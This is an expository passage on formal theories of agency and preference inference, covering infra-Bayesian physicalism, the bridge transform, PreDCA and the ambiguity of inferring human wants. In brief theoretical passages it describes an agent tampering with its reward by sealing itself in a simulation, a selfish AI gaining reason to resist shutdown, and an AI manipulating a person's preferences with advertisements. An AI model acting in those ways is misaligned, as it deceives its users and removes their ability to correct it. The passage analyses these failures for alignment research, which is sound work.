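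An agent may destroy what it values by observing it. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maximiser, Clippy, outside a box of scrap metal, with levers that control manipulators inside the box. Opening a shutter lets Clippy see the shape of the metal but also makes the manipulators thrash about and ruin it. Clippy can open the shutter occasionally to learn how the levers work, but it must leave the shutter closed to make paperclips and keep them intact, so it spends most of its time producing a reward it can't see.

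Her essay also proves a regret bound for problems in which the agent sees labels without knowing what they mean. For example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. The bound requires that nothing be irreversible and that the experiments have a limited expected length.

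A goal defined in a fixed ontology can also stop referring to anything. This happens if the agent makes a sequence of observations that the ontology's rules imply is impossible, because no refinement then fits. A suitable ontology should therefore allow every possible sequence of observations, while still connecting its states to observations closely enough for the agent to learn about those states. Instrumental states meet the first requirement because every possible environment, including ones that behave at random, corresponds to one.

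Instrumental reward functions also improve on the utility functions from the section on preference, which made every policy optimal. Those utility functions depend on the agent's past actions, whereas an instrumental reward depends only on the present state of the environment. Kosoy thinks this makes it a better model of goal-directed behaviour. She also thinks that being optimal for some instrumental reward is a stronger condition, though she doesn't prove how much it excludes.

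But a program whose goal is defined by possible observations can still tamper in one way, by sealing itself permanently inside a perfect simulation of a full tray. Every future experiment would then give the same results as a full tray would, so by definition the program would be in the same instrumental state and get the same reward. Replacing the lamp would not have this effect if the program could still walk next door and look in the tray, because its instrumental state would include the fact that it would find no doses.

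Goals about what happens after the agent's death raise a similar problem. For example, a bodyguard robot may be able to save its client only by blocking a bullet that will destroy the robot. If we represent death as a special observation that repeats forever, the robot ends up in the same instrumental state whether or not the client survives, so it can't prefer dying to save the client over dying for nothing. Kosoy considers letting the robot continue as a "ghost" that observes the world without affecting it, but calls this a fragile construct.

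### Hypotheses about physics and programs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that describe the whole universe, including the agent, from outside, rather than treating the agent's observations as fundamental. On AXRP, Kosoy illustrates the problem this avoids with a robot whose camera is covered by a towel. AIXI-like agents apply Occam's razor to descriptions of their own observations, and "every pixel is black" is a very short description. Suppose it takes 15 extra bits to say that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. That hypothesis then starts with about 1/33,000 of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation counts against it until something covers the camera. A physicist would give it far less weight, because describing one particular camera in terms of particles takes an enormous number of bits.

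The same objection applies to a goal attached to a map between ontologies. If "paperclip" is a basic term, it takes few bits to add that the constants of nature change when all paperclips are red.

In the new framework, a hypothesis covers both physical histories and the outputs of programs. Φ is the set of possible physical histories, and it can differ between hypotheses. Γ is the set of *computational universes*. Each member γ of Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration, so one might assign 63 to a program that multiplies 7 by 9, and another might assign 42. The hypothesis Θ is a set of probability distributions, of the kind used in infra-Bayesianism, over pairs (γ, φ), where φ is a history in Φ. It expresses how the physical world depends on the outputs of programs.

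To find itself, the agent searches the physical world for places where its own source code is running and checks what inputs the code receives there. The agent should expect to observe those inputs if the hypothesis is true. If its code doesn't run anywhere, it can more or less ignore the hypothesis, since its decisions will have no effect in that world.

A physicalist agent's utility depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. If the agent wants diamonds, we pick a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and consider programs that simulate that physics. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the corresponding simulation. The agent needn't see the diamonds, and the definition keeps its meaning if the agent later adopts a different theory of physics. We can also compare what two physicalist agents want, because their utility functions are over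 the same things. That comparison didn't make sense for agents with different sensors and utility functions over observations.

The definition assumes that value belongs to computations, which not everyone will accept. Taken literally, it implies that an accurate computer simulation of a diamond is as good as a diamond. An agent that wanted a full tray of medicine might therefore be satisfied with running a program that simulates one, which would help the patients next door no more than a fake lamp would.

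### The bridge transform

The *bridge transform* works out which programs the universe runs by checking whether the physical world would be different if a program's output were different. For each physical history, the transform produces a set α of computational universes that the history leaves open. If every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe has computed 7 × 9 somewhere. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the history can depend on the answer. Marcus Ogren explains in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) that in such a history nobody ever entered 7 × 9 on a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

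In symbols, Br(Θ) contains every weighting θ of triples (γ, α, φ), with total weight at most 1, that meets two conditions:

- θ gives weight to a triple only if γ is a member of α. The true computational universe must be one of those left open.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace γ by s(γ) in each triple, delete the triples in which s(γ) is not in α, and ignore α in the rest. The resulting weighting of pairs must belong to Θ.

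The second condition tests whether the world would differ if the outputs were different. It replaces the outputs with others that are possible according to α and checks whether the hypothesis allows them alongside the same physical history.

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is green if the output is 1 and red if it is 0. The hypothesis doesn't specify the output. We see green and test α = {0, 1}, which would mean that the program isn't running. Replacing 1 with 0 gives the pair (0, green), which the hypothesis forbids, so this α fails. With α = {1}, the replacement falls outside α, so we delete it and α passes. The program must therefore be running. If the lamp is instead always green whatever the program outputs, the hypothesis allows (0, green), so α = {0, 1} passes and the program needn't be running.

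Whether a program is running can also be a matter of probability. Suppose the lamp is green with probability 0.7 if the program's output is 1 and with probability 0.4 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.4 for green and 0.3 for red, a total of 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest possible probability that the program isn't running, so here it runs with a probability of at least 0.3.

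The test works only if the hypothesis leaves the program's output open. If a single probability distribution made the output certain to be 1, every alternative would fail the test, and the program would count as running no matter what the lamp did. Ordinary Bayesian hypotheses therefore imply that more or less every program is always running, which is why the theory needs sets of distributions.

### The monotonicity problem

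For the lamp that is always green, both α = {0, 1} and α = {1} pass the test. In general, the transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel chose this because they wanted more detail about the world to only narrow down the possibilities, and a closer look might always reveal a computation in some small feature that nobody had noticed.

Because the agent judges its actions by the worst case, this uncertainty means that it can want a program to run but can never want one not to run. Suppose it can switch on or off a computer that simulates someone suffering, and its loss is 10 if that program runs anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. Even with the computer off, the program might still be running unnoticed, so the worst-case loss is 10 either way and the agent has no reason to switch the computer off. If the agent instead wants the program to run, with a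 loss of 10 if it doesn't and 0 if it does, it will switch the computer on, because that guarantees a loss of 0.

As Kosoy notes, one consequence is that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and another is that creating a causally separate world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. This is a serious fault in a theory meant to describe human values, since many people would prefer an empty world to one full of torture. It would also give a selfish AI a strong reason to resist being shut down.

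Kosoy and Appel offered several responses. The one they found most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another was that an agent has never died before, so it can never be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering might then be expecting an afterlife. That would save the formalism, but it misdescribes people who want to die because they expect nothing afterwards.

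Ogren's revision uses a *conservative bridge transform*, which keeps only the cases in which α is as large as possible, so that a program counts as running only where the physical world requires it. It then restores whatever is needed to pass the swapping test and keep the set closed and convex. If the computer is off and nothing else depends on the simulation, the only case left is the one in which the program isn't running. The loss is then 0, so the agent has a reason to switch the computer off. Ogren credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The revision also allows selfish agents with several copies to care about all of them, while in Kosoy and Appel's version, only the best-off copy counted.

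The revision gives up the property that the original transform was built to have, which is that narrowing a hypothesis never introduces a possibility that the broader one excluded. Suppose there is one possible physical history, and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform concludes that the program isn't running. If the agent then adopts a narrower hypothesis, that the output is certainly 1, the transform concludes that the program is running, because under this theory an agent can't be certain of an output unless something computes it. In their original work, Kosoy and Appel considered keeping only the maximal cases, and expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren says that the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents is now the biggest gap in the framework, so it isn't yet clear whether Kosoy and Appel were right.

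The framework was built to stop agents from treating their own observations as special, and Ogren says it also handles unobserved rewards, alignment between agents and several other problems. He takes this as evidence that it captures a deeper truth about agency. But it handles unobserved rewards by assuming that value attaches to computations, which is as doubtful as anything the assumption is used to explain.

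### What PreDCA needs from a definition of agency

PreDCA, which Kosoy later renamed Physicalist Superimitation, is a proposal for an AI that works out what its user wants and acts on it. The initials stand for precursor detection, classification and assistance. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI does the following:

1. Use the bridge transform to find the programs that are running, and use g to find which of them are agents.
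2. Pick out the *precursors*, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. The person who switched it on is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the cable.
3. Discard the hypothesis if a precursor looks like a hostile intelligence that is simulating the AI in order to manipulate it.
4. Identify the user among the remaining precursors, for example by how directly each one's actions affect what the AI observes.
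5. Infer the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and act to maximise it.

The AI receives no reward signal, so it has none to tamper with. It also gains nothing by changing the user's preferences, because it considers only behaviour from before it was switched on.

PreDCA needs a definition of agency that can find agents in a complete description of the universe, whereas most of the measures in earlier sections start with a system whose actions and observations somebody has already identified. The definition must pick out the user, and not the company the user works for or one half of the user's brain. It must return a utility function as well as a score, and that function must make sense for people who make mistakes. Kosoy suspects that the utility function becomes somewhat ambiguous for imperfect agents, and thinks that one could probably settle the ambiguity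 arbitrarily or by choosing cautiously. That would be acceptable if the candidate utility functions differed only over small things, but nothing so far shows that they would.

The definition of a precursor also has a gap. To test whether a programmer could have prevented the AI from existing, we ask what would have happened if she had acted differently. If, under the hypothesis, she certainly built the AI, supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis and the question has no answer. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's behaviour open. Kosoy also worries that nobody has a good enough method for telling humans from other precursors, and that an AI confident it had identified its user correctly would defer to that person only as far as the inferred utility function required. An error in the definition of agency could then be very hard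 to correct.

These ideas also apply to the test systems, although the results are again inferred. If someone holds an ice pack against the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat overheats the room, so its behaviour fits a goal about the sensor's reading better than a goal about the room's temperature. If someone moves a rook on the physical board without updating the chess engine's record, the engine continues the game in its memory, and so does the lookup table if it gets its positions from the same record.

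The bridge transform treats tables differently depending on how they were made. If someone filled in the table by running the engine, a different output would have meant a different entry, so the universe has run the engine's program for every position in the table, even those that never come up in a game. If the entries came from rolling dice and matched the engine's moves by luck, they would have been the same whatever the program's output, and the table would give no reason to think that the program had run. The stone would also be the same whatever the program's output, so Ogren's version doesn't count it as running the chess engine. The original version can't rule out that the stone is running it.

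## Whether behaviour determines what a system wants

PreDCA relies on inferring a user's utility function from what the user did. The general task of inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that the person chooses well apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because human mistakes are often systematic. They find that behaviour is then compatible with any reward function.

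### A planner and a reward

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

Suppose Anna can have tea or coffee, and she takes tea. At least four pairs fit this choice:

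| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 1 | Coffee |

The first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy is enough.

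More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation, including ones that never arise. They also assume that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation, though a situation can include everything that has happened so far. Their key assumption is that any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner.

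A helper who knows nothing about the planner therefore risks choosing badly for Anna. If her rewards could be anything from −1 to 1, bringing her tea might leave her 2 worse off than bringing coffee. Choosing by coin toss would leave her at most 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem, from work on corrupted reward signals, that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible.

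### Why simplicity doesn't choose

Armstrong and Mindermann show that our usual way of dealing with this kind of ambiguity, preferring simpler explanations, doesn't favour the explanation we believe if we measure simplicity by description complexity. Nobody believes that Anna hates tea and always picks what she hates, but this measure doesn't rule that out in favour of the explanation we do believe.

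Suppose Anna's whole policy takes a million bits to describe. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the policy also describes it, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. If specifying that step takes 20 bits, no pair can be shorter than 999,980 bits. One pair that fits has a planner that outputs Anna's policy whatever the reward, and a reward that is always 0. Its description is the policy plus a few bits, perhaps 1,000,020 in total, so it is within 40 bits of the simplest pair. The same is true of a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever Anna would do and 0 for anything else. It is also true of a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, combined with a reward of -1 for whatever Anna would do and 0 for anything else.

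So three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Whatever the sensible pair (p, R) is, the pair (−p, −R) has the opposite reward function and takes only a few more bits to describe. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is the same policy.

These results hold for any language in which operations such as reversing a sign or applying a planner take few bits to express. Some such restriction is necessary, because one could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-digit code and every other pair has a very long code.

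Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its input, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows a reward of 0 everywhere, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Even if the planner and the reward function had to be about equally complex, a pair could meet this requirement by using the first of these solutions in half of all situations and the second in the rest.

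Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to contain detailed judgements about which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to include the size of this bias and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's view of what is rational can change after they hear an argument, so the policy alone may not determine these judgements.

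One critic replied that the sensible pair could still be the simplest way to generate the policy, however complex that policy is. For example, the shortest program that plays a chess engine's moves is probably a search combined with a scoring rule. The critic also thought that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well enough. We could equally divide the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens.

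The reply is strong against the conjecture but much weaker against the reversed pair. Inserting two cancelling minus signs into a law of physics leaves its predictions unchanged, so the change doesn't matter. Reversing both signs in a description of Anna also leaves every prediction unchanged, but a helper who relied on the reversed description would bring her coffee. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes the underlying distinction between attributing wants in order to predict behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and attributing them in order to satisfy them, as a helper does. An attribution that predicts behaviour perfectly can still be useless to a helper.

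The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI can show someone advertisements that make her buy things she wouldn't otherwise buy. Under one pair, she is rational and wants these things whenever she has seen the advertisements, while under another, her wants never changed and the advertisements overrode her judgement. Both pairs fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy serves that function badly. They note the awkward consequence that an AI that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

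### Looking inside the planner

The theorem is about policies, so it leaves open whether a system's internal workings could reveal what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the internal workings might do so. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats nearly every hand he could have. But Bob has been betting very confidently, as if he had the one hand that beats hers, and Alice calls.

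She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

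This example also shows how much the experiments with the two medical treatments depended on knowing the agent's goal. If we don't know Alice's goal, her call supports two opposite beliefs about Bob's hand equally well.

Reading the algorithm helps show what a system wants only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the variables in a brain have no names.

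Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what someone wants requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The standard normative assumption is that people choose the best action most of the time and err at random. This is too strong, because under it, a repeated error counts as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few weaker assumptions would be enough, with data providing the rest.

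### Kosoy's formula

Kosoy's approach does without planners. The formula in *PreDCA* gives the probability that an agent G has the utility function U:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) ÷ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)],

where π is a random policy, as in the definition of g. A utility function is more probable if it has a short description and if few policies serve it as well as the agent's does. In logarithms this is g(G|U) − K(U), the agency score from the section on simple policies, so each additional bit of agency doubles the probability.

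In Anna's case, suppose that a random policy takes tea half the time and that "tea", "coffee" and "doesn't care" have equally long descriptions. Half of all policies do as well as Anna's at getting tea, so the weight of that goal doubles. Every policy does at least as well as hers at getting coffee, so the weight of that goal stays the same, as does the weight for not caring. The probabilities are therefore ½ for tea and ¼ for each of the others.

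The absurd explanations do badly under this formula. A utility of 0 everywhere gets no credit, because every policy does equally well on it. Reversing the utility function turns a good policy into a bad one. If the random draw favours short programs, the complexity penalty again excludes a utility function that rewards Anna for whatever she does.

However, the formula works because it assumes that agents tend to score well on their own utility functions. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It is very plausible and far simpler than a catalogue of human biases, but it doesn't come from behaviour. Kosoy is proposing the kind of additional assumption that they say is necessary, so the formula doesn't contradict their theorem.

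Systematic mistakes are a harder test. Suppose a woman chooses between fruit and cake on each of 20 weekdays and takes fruit on 16 of them. For simplicity, let a random policy choose either with equal probability each day. If her goal is to eat fruit, 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences do at least as well as hers, so g is 7.4 bits. If her goal is to eat fruit except on those four days, only her sequence does as well, so g is 20 bits. Specifying the four days takes about 12.2 more bits of description, which leaves 7.8 bits. The formula therefore hardly distinguishes four lapses from four days on which she wanted cake.

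If all four days were Fridays, "except on Fridays" might take only 5 bits. The second goal then has 15 bits against 7.4 for the first, and the formula favours it by about 190 to 1. She may want cake on Fridays, or she may be tired by the end of the week and regret eating it every time. The more regular a mistake is, the more the formula treats it as a want. Her other behaviour could correct this. If she asks a colleague to hide the cake on Fridays, a goal that includes eating it explains her request badly. Whether such evidence is usually enough is an open question.

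Kosoy told the trainees who planned to test g that the formula was only her best guess after thinking briefly. She named two theorems she would like to have. One is that if an agent's g is very high, we can infer its utility function almost unambiguously, at least for the distant future. The other is that if we infer one agent's utility function and give it to a second agent with some advantage, such as better sensors, the second agent eventually does better for the first agent than the first could do for itself.

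The second theorem matters because a useful assistant has to improve on its user. Kosoy points out that an agent with an infinite score already acts optimally, so an assistant cannot improve on it. If the score is finite, an assistant may be able to do better, but errors in the inferred utility function may outweigh the gains. She hopes that an advantage in sensors or computing power will compensate for these errors.

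### Does a highly agentic policy fix its utility function?

Kosoy expects to find a single best utility function for a highly agentic policy, but not for a stone. For the extreme case, she conjectured that if the same policy maximises expected utility under a known Solomonoff prior for two computable utility functions, u and v, then u and v must be *locally equivalent*.

This means that for every complete history x, there are a number of steps n, a positive number a and a number b such that

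u(y) = a·v(y) + b

for every complete history y that begins with the same n steps as x. In other words, once enough has happened, the two functions represent the same von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences about the rest. Kosoy didn't expect them to match from the start, because a small change in a few rewards may not alter the best policy.

In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R asked whether the utility functions u and u² count as different, since both are highest for the same histories. Kosoy answered that they do, because they rank gambles differently. For example, if one option guarantees an outcome with u = 0.5 and the other gives an even chance of u = 0.9 or u = 0, the guaranteed outcome has the higher expected value under u (0.5 against 0.45), but the gamble has the higher expected value under u² (about 0.41 against 0.25).

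The second question gives a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose an AI playing Go assigns some bizarre position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. Its strategy shouldn't change, because it never goes near that position. Kosoy agreed and gave a cleaner counterexample. Let v equal u except after some action that the best policy never takes, and let v always be 0 after that action. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't make the action more attractive, and the same policy is still optimal. But after the action, u can assign different values to different histories, while v assigns 0 to all of them, so the functions aren't locally equivalent.

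She suggested four repairs:

- Let utility depend only on observations, so that it can't refer to an untaken action directly.
- Use instrumental reward functions, which depend on the present state of the environment and not on past actions.
- Claim only that u and v agree on the histories that the policy can lead to.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that it would never take.

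She saw problems with the last two repairs. An assistant will often do things its user never would, so it needs to know what the user wants in the situations that the third repair leaves out. She also thought it unclear how to extend the fourth to agents with finite scores, which may not be optimal even in the situations they reach.

Another commenter then found a counterexample to the first repair. It works on the two-button machine. Let k be the number of green flashes before the first red one, and let

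u = 1 − 2^−k and v = 1 − 3^−k,

with both equal to 1 if red never comes. Suppose the prior gives a probability of ¾ to the environment in which left always gives green and right always gives red. After n green flashes, pressing left has an expected utility of at least 1 − 0.625 × 2^−n by u, and pressing right has at most 1 − 0.75 × 2^−n. For v the two figures are 1 − 0.5 × 3^−n and 1 − 0.75 × 3^−n. So "always left" is the best policy for both.

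To make u and v match on histories that begin with a run of n greens, a would have to be 1.5^n, which is 1.5 for n = 1, 2.25 for n = 2 and about 57.7 for n = 10. No single value of a works for every n, even if we consider only runs above some minimum length.

The difference could matter to an assistant that can offer the user either exactly two green flashes for certain, or a gamble with a 51% chance of green forever and a 49% chance of only one green flash. The gamble is worth slightly more under u (0.755 against 0.75), but the certain option is worth more under v (0.889 against 0.837). The assistant cannot tell from the user's policy which she would prefer, because the machine never offers her that choice.

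The commenter acknowledged a weakness in this counterexample. "Always left" is a very simple policy, so its agency score is close to 0, whereas Kosoy was interested in policies with infinite scores. The commenter suspected that the problem would persist for those policies but couldn't construct an example.

Kosoy has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form and says that other versions might be true. No one appears to have published a proof or refutation of a repaired version for highly agentic policies. Her older, weaker conjecture was roughly that if a policy scores highly enough under two interpretations, acting optimally on one should serve the other almost as well. A commenter objected that this wouldn't identify the utility function, and she replied that it didn't need to, since the aim is behaviour that serves the person. This seems a better target, because it ignores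 differences that never affect what anyone should do. But she thought her formal statement of the older conjecture was also false.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a similar claim about agency as a whole. They start from a definition with four conditions, mostly due to Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), and argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

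- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, so someone has to choose the boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world. In a learning program that uses a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network or around its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on which we choose.
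- **Source of action.** An agent causes its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down doesn't, and a bird that flaps its wings does. Testing this requires a choice of causal variables, and the result of Kenton's procedure depends on that choice.
- **Normativity.** An agent has goals. But even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" fits the goal of outputting that, and a reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour. Someone has to choose a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
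- **Adaptivity.** An agent adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of its goal. A fixed policy does respond to different inputs, but it also always gives the same response to the same input. Someone has to choose which changes in behaviour count.

Abel and colleagues call the set of four choices a *reference frame* and conclude that agency is always relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to later work.

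The argument shows that we need to make choices, but Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. Their claim about causes is only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give opposite verdicts. Their claim about adaptivity is that many systems have at least two frames that give different verdicts. Neither claim implies that all frames are equally good, or that plausible frames give different verdicts on clear cases. For example, we can draw a boundary around half of the stone and half of the thermostat, but nobody has a reason to.

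So the argument doesn't rule out a best frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but following Dennett, they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. This might well settle the boundary, because we can predict a lot more by drawing it around Anna than around her left arm and her teacup. It can't settle the goal in the same way, because all four explanations of her choice predict exactly the same behaviour.

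Some kinds of dependence are also fairly harmless. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but we can calculate either from the other. ADAM's dependence on a programming language is similar, since a high enough score in one ordinary language is also high in the others. Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting a verdict from one frame to another. It seems more useful to ask whether such rules exist than whether agency depends on a frame at all.

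### Stating the frame

A researcher could accept all this and state the frame along with the score. MacDermott and colleagues more or less do so by specifying which variable is the mouse's decision, which variable its goal concerns, and which utility function they are testing. Anyone who makes the same three choices should get the same score, just as people who measure a speed relative to the same track should get the same speed. Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures used in this way.

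This is a good answer for measurement because it lets other people see what a test left out. If a company reports that its content recommender isn't goal-directed towards clicks, a critic can ask for its goal-directedness score towards users' opinions. The two scores don't contradict each other, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the test.

Stating the frame is less helpful when nobody knows which variable to include. Safety researchers worry most about goals that no one thought to test for, and an accurate list of variables doesn't show which one is missing. Stating the frame is also not enough for a system that has to act. A helper might correctly report that Anna wants tea if we assume she is rational and coffee if we assume she is anti-rational, but it still has to bring her one or the other, so it has to commit to a frame.

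### People without a component for wants

All these methods assume that there is a utility function to find, which one commenter doubted in an online discussion. A good model of a person might have many psychological parts that together produce what we attribute to wants, and these parts might reinforce each other or conflict depending on the context. The model could even predict what the person says about wanting things without any part that represents a want. The critic who defended Occam's razor expects something similar from a better theory of the brain. We would then have to argue about which parts an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

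*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that alignment research has to stop treating preferences as basic. It calls approaches "preferentist" if they model human behaviour as roughly maximising preference satisfaction and treat maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality.

In the online discussion, a defender of wants replied that attributing wants to people lets us predict their behaviour with much less computation. Anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player, but a model that only simulated the parts of his mind would have to play chess as well as he does to predict this. This is a good reason to keep wants as a summary of behaviour. But people can use several such summaries, which agree in ordinary life and may disagree in unfamiliar situations, and a powerful AI would create many unfamiliar situations.

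The defender also asked how building an AI on false assumptions about wants could be bad, except by leading to results people don't want. Kosoy similarly argues that asking whether an AI is aligned only makes sense within a model in which people have values, so the model is appropriate for that question even if it's only approximate. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

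Comparing a system's wants to the sun's centre of mass works only if different precise definitions give nearly the same answer. Including or excluding some gas at the sun's edge barely moves its centre of mass, but whether cake on Fridays counts as a mistake or a want can completely change what an assistant should do. With the uniqueness conjecture, Kosoy tried to show that the answers agree for highly agentic systems, but even a proof wouldn't cover people, whose agency scores are finite.

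The verdicts on the four test systems are again inferred. The stone's g is 0 for every goal, so its behaviour leaves the starting weights 2^−K(U) in Kosoy's formula unchanged. If the thermostat is connected to a cooler, it behaves like a system that wants the room to be far from 20 degrees, or like one that wants 20 degrees and believes that it controls a heater. The formula gives the chess engine and the lookup table the same utility function because they have the same policy. The engine contains a scoring rule and a search for the highest score, but a programmer could negate the scores and make the engine search for the lowest one without changing any move. The table contains no scoring rule to interpret.
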